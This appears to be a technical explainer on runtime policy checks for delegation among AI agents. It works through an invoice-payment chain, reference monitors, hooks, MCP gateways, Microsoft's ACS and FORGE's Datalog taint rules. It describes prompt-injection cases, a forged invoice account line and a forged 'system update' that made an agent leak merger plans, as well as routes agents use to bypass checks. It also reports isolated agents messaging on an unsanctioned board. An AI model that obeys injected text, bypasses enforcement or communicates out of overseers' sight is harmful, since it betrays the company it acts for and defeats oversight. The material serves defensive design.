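# Runtime policy control of delegation between AI agents

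## How AI agents hand work to one another, and what a check before execution is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next proposal. Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent passes part of its work to another, which may pass part of it on again. Each handover gives another program some power to act, such as reading a mailbox or spending money, and the person who set the task may never have heard of that program. Runtime policy control means pausing a handover while the system is running and checking it against a written policy before it takes effect.

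### The agent loop and delegation

The model in an agent only produces text. The ordinary program around it, the host, gives it the user's request and a description of each available tool, such as a search function or a payment interface. The model then outputs a structured call that names a tool and its arguments, the host executes the call, and the result may shape what the model proposes next (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*). The call is only data until the host executes it, so a check belongs between the model's output and the execution.

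Delegation can use the same mechanism. An orchestrator, the agent that splits a task and assigns the parts, emits a call to another agent, and a host starts a second loop with the task text as input. The agent that receives the task, called a sub-agent, may have its own identity and credentials. Its only information about the original request is what the orchestrator passed along.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and some basis for trust between the parties. A program that calls a routine to sort a list transfers none of these, but a sub-agent told to "settle these invoices" has to choose what to pay and needs the power to pay it. If that power passes down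 a chain of agents while responsibility stays vague, it becomes hard to establish afterwards who was to blame.

Another weakness of long chains is that when A delegates to B and B to C, a small misreading at the top can reach the bottom unquestioned. This can happen because a model today complies with almost any request that triggers no hard safety rule. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind describe this with a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They propose building agents that notice an ambiguous request and challenge it. That would help, but it relies on the judgement of the same models that passed the misreading on, which is a reason to want a check outside them as well.

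### The invoice run

A company might, for example, pay its suppliers through agents. A user there lets an orchestrator, O, settle invoices until 18:00. O may pay only registered suppliers, and no more than 5,000 euros in total. O delegates the reading of the invoices to agent R and the payment to agent P. P delegates the bank transfer to agent B, which another company runs.

The user, O, P and B are principals, parties on whose authority someone acts. In order, they form a delegation chain, and each step from one to the next is a hop. A principal's scope is the set of resources, actions and limits it has received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes between grants, permissions and approvals. The user's instruction to O is a grant, which hands over part of the user's authority under conditions. A permission is one specific allowed operation,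 such as reading the invoice mailbox. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of either one sensitive step or a wider grant. P's ability to call a payment tool does not show that it has a grant, a permission or an approval.

Three kinds of interaction occur in the run, and as data they look different.

| | Delegation | Escalation | Subtask execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | O | P | B |
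| Recipient | P | O, or the user | the bank's payment interface |
| Task text | "Pay the invoices on this list" | "This account number differs from the supplier register. Pay anyway?" | a structured call: transfer, amount, account, reference |
| Attached context | R's list of suppliers, amounts and accounts | the invoice and the register entry | usually none |
| Authority passed | power to pay, with whatever limits O includes | none, though the answer may carry some | none; B uses a credential it already holds |

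Escalation here means passing a decision up to a person or a more authorised agent. It is largely unrelated to what security engineers call privilege escalation, where a program obtains or uses permissions that nobody gave it.

If O delegates too much to P, a later check can still stop the payment, but once the bank has accepted B's call, the money is gone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want failures in irreversible, high-stakes tasks to trigger immediate termination or referral to a human. Escalation can also cause harm, because a misleading question can result in an approval even though no authority goes up with the question.

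### The same run without any check

The user's sentence sets three limits, but none of them is part of the login for the company's payment account, which O's host holds. From the first hop on, the limits exist only as words in O's input.

At the second hop, R opens the mailbox. One invoice includes a line stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the finance department has approved immediate payment to the new account. If R's model acts on that line, the attack is a prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, message or tool result as if it were an instruction. The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the invoice as one body of text. Zhou and Zhang's remedy, in principle, is to separate what a source may inform from what it may authorise, so that an invoice can supply an amount but cannot approve a payment. The unchecked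 run does not enforce this separation, and R returns a list containing the new account number. O has no provenance for the number, that is, no record of which messages and documents may have influenced it.

O now briefs P, rewording the task as "Pay the invoices on this list today". This omits the condition about registered suppliers and replaces 18:00 with "today". O may also give P the full payment login, although a delegated scope should never be wider than the delegator's and can usually be narrower (the rule of attenuation). Even if O includes the 5,000 euro limit, P can apply it to each invoice separately, approve three invoices of 2,000 euros, and pay out 6,000.

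When P pays the account in the forged line, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term is much older than language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The output code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's,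 and could not specify which one it was using for which file. P similarly gets its power to pay from the company but the account number from a stranger.

The last hop crosses a company boundary. B receives an amount, an account number and P's request, but cannot see the user's grant, and the user's company can see little of B. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in a chain of three agents, the first may have no agreement with the third, and the middle one may prefer not to reveal its supplier. Timing can also cause failures. B may queue the transfer to run after 18:00, or carry on after the user cancels at 17:00. If the bank's acknowledgement gets lost and B tries again, B may pay the supplier twice.

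An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes nearly the same chain, with a payer, a bookkeeper agent and a banking agent. Ideally, only the banking agent holds banking authority, and the bookkeeper just needs to know that the request came from an authorised payer. In practice, the author argues, each further agent either reuses the original credential, which grants too much, or has none, which leaves no trace. The author calls the result "ghost permissions", meaning access that exists in practice but appears in no authorisation system. The author is developing one of the proposed remedies, and the cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

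### Reference monitor, decision point and enforcement point

Operating-system designers faced a version of this problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine would not protect data from these legitimate users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that its analysis and testing can be shown to be complete.

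The requirements are stricter than they sound. Anderson applied them to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system itself could be treated as the monitor instead, but with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Similarly to the hardware, a host that inspects every call to the payment tool but not the messages between agents does not always invoke its check.

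Anderson also noted that the concept assumes the system has positively identified every user at all times and protects its communications with them. That may be a fair assumption inside one company's host, but it plainly isn't for B, so a chain that leaves the company needs further proof of who is asking.

Network engineers later gave deciding and enforcing separate names. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) deals with routers that had to accept or refuse requests for reserved bandwidth. When a request arrives, a policy enforcement point in the router queries a policy decision point, often on another machine. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision, and the enforcement point accepts or refuses the request. The enforcement point must contact the decision point even when a request contains no policy information, since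 otherwise a sender could escape control by leaving that information out. For the same reason, a delegation between agents that arrives without a named user or a spending limit needs a check more than most.

The two terms became standard through OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) and its earlier versions, which specify how to write access rules. In XACML, the decision point can return "permit", "deny", "indeterminate" or "not applicable". It may also attach obligations, which are operations the enforcement point should perform along with the decision.

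In the invoice run, the enforcement point could be code in P's host that holds back the message to B and sends a description of it to the decision point. The decision point returns a verdict, such as allow, deny, modify or escalate. The interception point is the place in the run where the host can stop the message. Many agent frameworks provide hooks for this.

An instruction in a prompt meets none of Anderson's requirements. A developer can write "never pay more than 5,000 euros in total" into P's instructions, and the model may well comply nearly every time, but if it emits one transfer too many, the host still executes it. Invoices reach the model by the same route as the rule, so whoever writes an invoice can influence the component that should apply the rule. And nobody can test a language model on all possible inputs. Such instructions are still worth having because they make bad proposals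 rarer. A second model may also help to form the verdict, provided that the first model's call cannot run until the verdict is reached.

### What a check on a single call leaves open

Suppose the company does put an enforcement point in front of P's payment call. The call is to transfer 1,900 euros to a given account, with a given reference. The amount is below 5,000, it is 15:30, and P's credential is valid. P would make the same call whether the invoice was genuine or had a forged account number.

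Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, consider the moment of the tool call the right unit of analysis. They ask "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain", which the content of the call cannot answer. They propose evaluating two records together at that moment, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information behind the call came from. In the example, the first record leads back from P through O to the user's grant, and the second leads to a line in an email from outside the company.

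Zhou and Zhang doubt that even a well-informed check on the initiating call is enough, because a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, and a result can stay in use after the right to read its source has lapsed. They also treat crossing each boundary as a separate decision, so P's right to read the invoice list does not include a right to send it to B.

Before P's transfer goes out, the decision point needs the user's grant with its three limits, the hops from the user to P, the origin of the account number, and the sum P has already paid. A host that inspects only payment calls has almost none of this information. It would have had to start collecting it when O briefed R and then P.

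## Where an interaction between agents can be stopped for a check

Data passes through several pieces of ordinary software between O's decision to hand over the payments and the bank's acceptance of a transfer. A framework runs O's loop, something carries the brief to P, an interface connects P to its payment tool, and some program logs in to the payment account. The company can put an enforcement point in any of these places. An enforcement point near the start has access to more information about why a payment is happening, while one near the end is harder to bypass, so a single enforcement point is rarely enough.

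### A hook inside the agent framework

An agent framework is a library that supplies the loop, so developers don't have to write it. Many frameworks let a developer register a hook, a function that the framework calls at a fixed moment. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation of one such framework, lists five moments: before the loop starts, before and after each model call, and before and after each tool call. The hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments and can block the call, change it or pause it until a person approves.

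None of the five is specific to handovers. If O reaches P through a tool call, a hook in O's process receives the brief as the call's arguments, and a hook in P's process can hold the work before P's loop starts. The framework marks neither event as a transfer of authority, so the developer has to know that a call to P hands over the power to pay, while a call to a search function does not.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists the hooks that work with Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking each tool call against a signed record of what the agent may do. The frameworks LangChain, CrewAI and OpenClaw and the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor also have hooks that fire before a tool call or shell command. The only entry for messages between agents is a proposed extension to the A2A communication protocol.

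Because the hook is part of the host, it can use the conversation and earlier calls, and it still checks calls that the model requests because of a prompt injection. Uchibeke offered a 5,000 dollar bounty to people who tried to talk an agent into unauthorised actions. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Uchibeke works for a vendor, APort Technologies, and the test compared different policies, not different places for the check. The hook worked when the framework called it, but the test does not show how often someone could bypass it.

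The hook can be easy to bypass. Uchibeke's design assumes that the framework calls it every time. If P can run shell commands, the hook can inspect the command that starts a script but not what the script then does. NVIDIA, whose guidance Uchibeke cites, considers application-level controls insufficient for this reason.

In Strands, plain hooks can also undo one another because they edit a shared record of the event. If two hooks edit the same field, the later edit silently overwrites the earlier one. Interventions avoid this because each handler returns a decision to the framework, which skips the remaining handlers after a denial. An agent in another framework still needs its own version of the hook, and Microsoft observes that companies have to rewrite the same policy for each framework they use.

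### A message router between agents

A hook in O's process covers only what O does. A company with many agents can instead send all their messages through one central service. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system with separate operations for sending a message and for handing over work. A message leads to a read-only reply. A handover goes through only if the sender has permission to create work. The service then ties the task to one recipient and gives it an identifier that approvals and results can refer to. In the invoice run, O could freely ask R what a line on an invoice means but would have to submit "Pay the invoices on this list" as a handover.

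The separation works only if the recipient can't act on a mere message. Otherwise O's model could phrase the instruction as a question, and P might pay. AZOWL's default setup for a customer's computer starts the agent in read-only mode with no permitted tools, which removes most of that risk.

Hong compared AZOWL's components with an application built on LangGraph, another agent framework, in 28 runs on synthetic data. Both refused handovers from agents without permission, and neither turned a conversation into a task. Each system had only one run per condition, so the results are weak evidence about reliability. They also don't show that a central service works better, since the LangGraph application achieved the same results with custom code.

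A router receives each message's sender, recipient, text and any attachment, whichever framework the agents use. It could refuse a brief without the user's limits. But it does not receive the account number's history unless R's host sends it, and it is not involved in the tool calls P makes afterwards. Hong reports a related gap in AZOWL, which checks some commands before they run but has a shell monitor that may flag an agent's activity only after it has happened.

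Two agents that can reach each other directly can bypass the router. The router can hold P's request to B, but it can't hold B's onward messages, which travel through another company's systems. A2A, which could carry P's request, requires agents to authorise sensitive actions but, as Uchibeke notes, doesn't specify how.

### A gateway in front of tools

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to databases, files and outside services. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the protocol has no built-in point for checking a call against a policy before it runs, that anyone can host a tool server, and that tool descriptions go directly to the model.

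A gateway adds a point where agents' tool calls can be checked. Agents connect to the gateway, which forwards approved calls to the tool servers, so one policy covers agents from every framework. The gateway receives the tool's name, the arguments and any credential sent with the call. It can also inspect the tool descriptions, which are another route for prompt injection. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party overview of Microsoft's open-source package of that name, the package's gateway scans the descriptions for hidden instructions and raises an alert when a description changes between calls.

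The gateway lacks context, like any check on a single call. O's brief to P passes through the gateway only if the company offers P as a tool.

An agent can also avoid the gateway by calling a tool server directly if the server accepts the connection, as many do. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication, according to Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* (2026). Tools that are part of the host, such as local file access, may send nothing through a gateway.

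### A connector that alone holds the credentials

A check is much harder for agents to avoid if they hold no login credentials. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) put the credentials for consequential actions in a connector, a program outside the model that carries out approved actions. In the invoice run, the company would move the payment login from O's host to the connector. P's model could still request any transfer, and a script started by P could still contact the payment interface, but neither would have the login. They call this interception "by credential topology, not convention". Just before using a credential, the connector checks with the decision point that the permission is still current, and no relevant new event is allowed to enter the record between that check and the action.

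For actions that need the credential, this comes closer than a hook, router or gateway to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor is always invoked. But Bhadane and colleagues assume complete interception in their proofs and did not test it. Their evaluation replayed 42 cases they had written themselves, with scripted proposals instead of a live agent. Two of the four authors have addresses at RunCtrl, which apparently sells such controls.

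The connector controls only actions that require its credentials. R can put a confidential price list into a message without the payment login. A second copy of the login, in an old script or an administrator's console, also lets payments bypass the connector. Bhadane and colleagues call this governance bypass and exclude it from their guarantee. They want the company to list every operation that changes a record or commits the company to an outside party, and to either route old programs through the control layer or declare that the layer doesn't cover them. Even then, the company's connector can hold P's request to B but not the transfer, which B makes with its own credential.

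### Seven mediation points and eight intervention points

A check can also run at different moments in an agent's loop, and two recent designs list these moments. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes one central component that makes decisions and directs a company's network, identity, endpoint and data systems to enforce them. This component is present at seven "mediation points". Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), announced in June in *Introducing Agent Control Specification* (Crumm, 2026), defines eight "intervention points". The table follows P through the run and pairs the points from the two lists, but only approximately, because the lists divide the loop differently.

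| What happens | Tallam's mediation point | ACS intervention point |
|---|---|---|
| P's session starts | none | agent_startup |
| O's brief arrives | none | input |
| P's host sends the brief and R's list to the model | none | pre_model_call |
| P's model settles on a course of action | plan formation | post_model_call |
| P looks up the supplier register | context retrieval | pre_tool_call and post_tool_call, if the lookup is a tool call |
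| P's model picks the payment tool | tool selection | post_model_call |
| P's model fills in the amount and account | argument generation | post_model_call |
| P's host is about to send the call | action commit | pre_tool_call |
| The result comes back | output return | post_tool_call |
| P reports to O | none | output |
| The system seals the record of the action | audit emission | none |
| P's session ends | none | agent_shutdown |

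Tallam considers plan formation the most powerful point for a check, because a policy can evaluate the intended steps together before any of them runs. However, current frameworks offer the least explicit hook there. Existing systems most often check at action commit, since it coincides with the tool call. By then, less information is available about what the agent meant to achieve, and once the action has been sent, the company can only try to compensate for it.

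Tallam also distinguishes mediation (being present and recording) from enforcement. The component should be present even where it never intervenes, because later decisions depend on earlier events. For example, a decision on P's transfer could use what the component recorded when R returned the list.

According to Tallam, all agents have these seven points, though some frameworks expose them less explicitly. That claim seems too strong for a simple loop like P's. The model outputs the tool's name and arguments together, so the host can stop the call at only one point, where Tallam counts three. The model may also not have written out its plan yet, and a policy can't evaluate the plan unless the framework makes the model write it down first.

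ACS follows the older division between deciding and enforcing. In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the host is the enforcement point and ACS is the decision point. At each of the eight moments, the host sends a snapshot of the situation, and ACS turns it into a policy input with five parts:

- *intervention_point* names the moment.
- *policy_target* holds the value under evaluation, such as a tool's arguments.
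- *snapshot* contains the wider context that the host supplied.
- *annotations* contains the results of classifiers or other models that ran beforehand.
- *tool* describes the tool, including sensitivity labels.

For O's handover to P, the input could look like this, with invented content in Microsoft's structure:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
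    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "task": "Pay the invoices on this list today" }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "tool_call": {
      "name": "delegate_to_P",
      "args": { "task": "Pay the invoices on this list today" }
    },
    "user_grant": {
      "total_limit_eur": 5000,
      "until": "18:00",
      "payees": "registered suppliers"
    },
    "paid_so_far_eur": 0,
    "chain": ["user", "O"]
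  },
  "annotations": { "injection_classifier": { "score": 0.12 } },
  "tool": {
    "name": "delegate_to_P",
    "clearance": ["payments"],
    "security_labels": ["internal"]
  }
}
```

A policy could deny this handover because the user's grant has a spending limit and the brief has none. It can compare the two only because the host put the grant into the snapshot. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so on every call the host has to supply earlier payments, approvals and the sensitivity of documents already read. The same policy, snapshot and annotations always produce the same verdict, but if the host leaves out the grant, that verdict doesn't take the limit into account.

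ACS was at version 0.3.1-beta in June 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes it as a public preview whose interfaces may change, and as the policy layer for version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit is also changing quickly. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a technology review, cites release notes for version 4.0.0 and advises users to pin exact versions and budget for migration even at minor releases.

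ACS has no point for messages between agents, and a developer can't add one because the list of eight points is fixed. A handover therefore reaches the policy as a tool call by O, as in the example, or as ordinary input when P's host receives it.

The toolkit around ACS does cover messages between agents, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. The document lists the time to evaluate a policy as less than 0.1 milliseconds. For a message between agents, verifying a signature adds 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the handshake at first contact adds 10 to 50. These additional steps concern who sent the message and how far that sender is trusted. The policy must still determine whether O may hand P this particular task.

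Not every installation includes the message checks. When Microsoft (2026) announced the toolkit in April, it suggested that teams start with the policy engine and add the identity package when they have several agents. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes the version for Strands, which is a gate on tool calls.

### Having a hook and having authorization

A hook is a point where code can run. Authorization is a decision about whether a given principal may perform a given action with given arguments. A capability gate falls between the two and determines whether an agent can use a tool at all. P passes such a gate because it has the payment tool.

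Siddique (2026), from Microsoft's toolkit team, writes that the company's Agent Framework supplies hooks and support for A2A, while the toolkit adds the policy enforcement.

Dantuluri and Sundi examined what four widely used systems provide if the developer adds nothing. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the model's output and considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen credential, privilege escalation through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. From these they derived eight requirements, including narrower authority at each hop, fast revocation, and decisions made outside the model.

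| System | Version | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 1.2.10 | executed, with a scripted agent | none of eight |
| CrewAI | 1.15.13 | inspection of the code that runs tools | none of eight |
| AutoGen | 0.7.5 | inspection of the code that runs tools | none of eight |
| MCP authorization | revision of 28 July 2026 | reading of the specification | some, mostly in part |

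MCP does better because its specification restricts each access token to one server and because servers validate tokens outside the model. It has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. The paper's tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit.

The evidence for the four systems varies in strength. Only the LangGraph result comes from running an agent, and because that agent was scripted, the test can show that an out-of-scope call executes but not how often a real model would make one. For CrewAI and AutoGen, Dantuluri and Sundi inspected the classes that execute tools, so they could have missed a hook on messages elsewhere in the framework. Uchibeke lists CrewAI among products with a hook before tool calls, but the hook comes without rules, so CrewAI can have it and still meet none of the requirements.

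Dantuluri and Sundi both work at VotalAI, which sells a product to address this gap, and they have not released the authorization broker they built as a remedy. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Their main finding has some independent support. Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which they cite, found that LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit all had capability gates, but none checked each call's actual arguments by default.

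### Channels that no check covers

Complete mediation is another name for Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their principles of secure design in 1975, and Tallam extends it from single accesses to every step of an agent's loop. Tallam argues that if the decision component is present at every observable point, a violation could not go undetected anywhere in the loop.

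But agents can also influence each other outside the loop, through things not built for messaging. R could save its list to a shared folder, and P could read it there. A policy might allow both the write and the read, and no single event would represent R giving P an account number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

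An approved channel can have the same effect. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit can check an agent's decision to subscribe to a data stream but does not inspect the individual messages in it. If P subscribed to a stream that R writes to, one approval would cover everything R later wrote to it.

A company can run each agent in an isolated environment with no network or file access by default and open only the paths that lead through a check, instead of inspecting every channel. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, as Uchibeke describes it, limits an agent's network connections to an approved list, restricts where it can write files, and runs the policy engine in a separate process that a compromised agent can't override. Microsoft also recommends containers and network rules underneath its toolkit, which works at the application level.

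Isolation of this kind has no information about suppliers or spending limits, so it can't replace a check on the payment, but it can make P's request more likely to reach one. The agents can still send anything over the open paths, including an instruction hidden in an invoice list that the router has approved.

### When the checker is down

A check also adds a component that can fail. The decision point may crash, the network may lose the request, or the policy may contain an error. In such cases, a system that fails open lets the interaction go ahead, and one that fails closed blocks it.

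Most of these designs fail closed. ACS returns a denial on any runtime error, and the host must block the action if a policy requires approval and no approval system is available. Tallam's architecture withholds an action if any system that must enforce the decision before the action runs cannot do so. Open Agent Passport denies the call when the authorization service is unavailable. An operator can choose to fail open during development or migration, and the log then records that choice.

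Strands Agents lets the developer of each handler decide what happens when the handler fails. By default, an error aborts the agent's run, but the developer can choose to treat it as a denial or let the call proceed. The documentation recommends denial for security checks and letting the call proceed for less critical handlers such as logging.

Failing closed on errors doesn't protect against missing rules. Microsoft's toolkit denies actions on runtime errors but allows every action if no policy is loaded. A developer who forgets the policy files can see a dashboard that reads "governed" while every call goes through. In the toolkit's strict mode, which denies whatever no rule explicitly allows, the same mistake causes a visible outage. Microsoft also warns that a typo in a policy file can silently disable all the deny rules.

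Failing closed reduces availability. If the decision point goes down at 17:40 and comes back at 18:10, P pays nobody during that time. By then the user's grant has expired, so the suppliers wait until the user issues a new one. If one central decision point serves every agent in the company, an outage stops all their work at once. An attacker who can't get a payment approved may still be able to stop payments, for instance with an invoice that makes the checker crash. Switching the check off also becomes more tempting the longer an outage lasts.

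ACS allows the decision component to run inside each host. This protects against network failures, but the company then has to keep every copy of the policy up to date. The company can also choose, for each action, what happens when the check fails. During an outage, R could continue reading invoices while P's transfers wait.

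## Policies that depend on what has already happened

A check that examines one request at a time can permit every step of a leak. Suppose a company lets an agent read confidential files, because some tasks need them, and also lets it send email. If the agent reads a confidential price list and then emails the contents to a stranger, neither request breaks a rule, but together they leak the list.

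In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) staged such a leak with an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini. They asked it to summarise a document about another company and email the summary. The document ended with a forged "system update", which contained an order to forward top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor and a claim that the head of security had approved the address. The agent had instructions not to leak data, but it sent the plans in all five trials.

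A rule about single requests can stop this leak if it is strict enough. Under one policy in the test, the agent could write only to recipients with at least its own security clearance. This rule needs no history, and nothing leaked in five trials. But an agent cleared for top-secret files could never email an outsider, even about a public document. Another policy let the agent read anything and blocked an outside email only when both untrusted text and sensitive data might have influenced it. This policy also stopped the leak and left the agent more freedom. However, the decision point can apply it only with a record of earlier events.

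In the invoice run, that record has to cover several agents. R opens the mailbox and P pays, so a history of P's own actions doesn't contain the invoice.

### How FORGE records what influenced an action

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor, FORGE, that keeps this record as a graph and evaluates rules over it before each action. Each node is an event, which can be a message, a tool call or a tool result. Events that have an outside effect or are otherwise sensitive, such as a transfer or an email, are called actions. When an agent is about to perform an action, FORGE holds it back as a candidate action until there is a verdict, which does not depend on the model's reasons for proposing it.

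The order of events in a log doesn't show what could have influenced the candidate. If an unrelated agent opens a hostile document a second before P pays, the document comes first in the log although nothing from it reached P. FORGE therefore uses a happens-before relation, adapted from one that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined for distributed systems in 1978. It holds in three basic cases and along any chain of them:

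- The same agent, user or tool produced the first event and later the second.
- An agent received the first event as a message before it produced the second.
- The first event is a tool call and the second is its result, or the first is a result that an agent read before it produced the second.

If no such chain connects two events, they count as concurrent, and the policy treats neither as an influence on the other.

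Short pieces of code around the framework's model calls, messages and tool calls report each new event and the events that went into it. Nobody can tell for certain which parts of its input a model used, so FORGE draws an edge from every message in the input to the model's output. An edge means only that one event may depend on another. An extra edge can cause an unnecessary refusal, but a missing one can let a forbidden action through.

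When P proposes a transfer, FORGE follows the edges backwards and collects every event it reaches. This set, the backward slice, includes the invoice.

### From facts to a verdict

Users write FORGE's policies in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog program starts from facts, which in FORGE describe events (this is a tool call), provenance (this event depends on that one) and the domain (this account belongs to that supplier). Rules derive further statements from these facts. For example, `Deny(x) :- Payment(x), Tainted(x)` means "deny x if x is a payment and x is tainted". Any statement that is neither a fact nor derivable from the facts counts as false.

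For each candidate action, the check runs as follows:

1. FORGE finds the message that led to the action.
2. It waits until the policy engine's copy of the graph contains the whole backward slice.
3. It gathers the facts about the action, the slice and the caller's verified identity.
4. The engine derives every statement that follows from the facts and rules.
5. If the results include a denial, FORGE blocks the action. If they include a permission and no denial, it releases the action. If they include neither, the operator's default applies.

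A denial overrides any permission, so nobody can accidentally reopen a blocked route by adding a rule that allows it. The default matters most when a fact is missing. If the default is "allow" and the policy contains only deny rules, P's payment goes out when nobody has marked the invoice as untrusted. If the default is "deny" and a rule allows only payments with an approval on record, a missing approval stops the payment.

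The agent waits for each verdict, so the evaluation has to finish. Plain Datalog guarantees this because rules can only combine names that already occur in the facts and the rules. With n names, a predicate with k places can be true of at most nᵏ combinations, so only finitely many statements are possible. Each round of the evaluation either adds at least one of them or is the last. Rules may contain "not" if the engine can finish computing a predicate before another rule uses its negation. This condition, called stratification, excludes circular rules such as "deny x if x is not denied" and ensures that each set of facts has exactly one result.

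FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, which weakens the guarantee. If a function uses a language model to check whether a text reveals private details, the result may differ from one call to the next.

### The forged invoice as facts and rules

Leaving out the calls that open the mailbox and the supplier register, the invoice run gives these facts by the time P proposes its transfer:

```
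UntrustedInput(invoice).
DependsOn(r_list, invoice).
DependsOn(o_brief, user_request).
DependsOn(o_brief, r_list).
DependsOn(transfer, o_brief).
DependsOn(transfer, register_entry).
Payment(transfer).
```

A cautious company might refuse any payment that untrusted text may have influenced:

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(x)    :- Payment(x), Tainted(x).
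```

The middle rule is recursive, since it defines taint in terms of taint, and it therefore works across any number of agents. The engine derives the verdict in five steps:

1. `Tainted(invoice)`, because the invoice is untrusted input.
2. `Tainted(r_list)`, because R's list depends on the invoice.
3. `Tainted(o_brief)`, because O's brief to P depends on R's list.
4. `Tainted(transfer)`, because P's proposal depends on the brief.
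5. `Deny(transfer)`, because the proposal is a tainted payment.

Nothing further follows, so the evaluation ends and FORGE blocks the transfer. O's rewording of the task doesn't change this result, because the rules use the edges, not the text.

The same policy also blocks every honest payment, because P pays in response to invoices and all invoices come from outside. It blocks even a transfer to the account number in the supplier register, since P's model also had O's brief in its input. Security researchers call this label creep, because labels such as "tainted" only accumulate, until the system can do little useful work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the layout, size and make-up of simulated agent systems. They found that a better design reduces the loss of useful work but can't fully prevent it.

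The company therefore needs an endorsement rule, under which a value from an untrusted source counts as trustworthy once it has passed an independent check. It could replace the last of the three rules with these:

```
Deny(x) :- Payment(x), Tainted(x), not AccountEndorsed(x).
AccountEndorsed(x) :- PaysSupplier(x, s), PaysAccount(x, n),
                      RegisteredAccount(s, n).
```

If an honest invoice names supplier s and account n, and the register lists the same pair, the engine derives the endorsement and no denial follows. The forged invoice's account number differs from the one in the register, so the denial applies.

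This rule endorses only the account. An invoice with the right account and an inflated amount would still pass, so the company would need a similar check of the amount against a purchase order. P must also have no way to edit the register. Otherwise a forged invoice could cause P to change the entry and then pay. A rule can enforce the 5,000 euro limit by adding up P's earlier transfers. Palumbo and colleagues take a similar approach to a coding agent's unchecked edits, blocking further edits when the total exceeds 1,000 lines. The 18:00 deadline is harder to enforce because FORGE's language has no built-in notion of time, so the policy author has to handle timestamps by hand.

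Anyone who can trigger an endorsement can abuse it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a formal language for agent programs, restricts endorsement in two ways. Endorsing a value raises the trust in it without making a secret value public, and the endorsement has no effect if untrusted data influenced whether the program reached it. Under these rules, the invoice's claim that the finance department has approved the payment can't endorse anything, and neither can a decision that P's model makes after reading the claim. *SafeFlow* (2026), a similar system for groups of agents, lets a model point to evidence for releasing an action but doesn't let the model's explanation authorise the release. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a permission to release data works once, for one actor, one destination and one payload, and only for particular versions of the source data.

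### What endorsement gained on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues compared broad taint with endorsement on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions. The agent used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They tested each configuration five times, and each test included 97 tasks without an attack and 949 runs with one.

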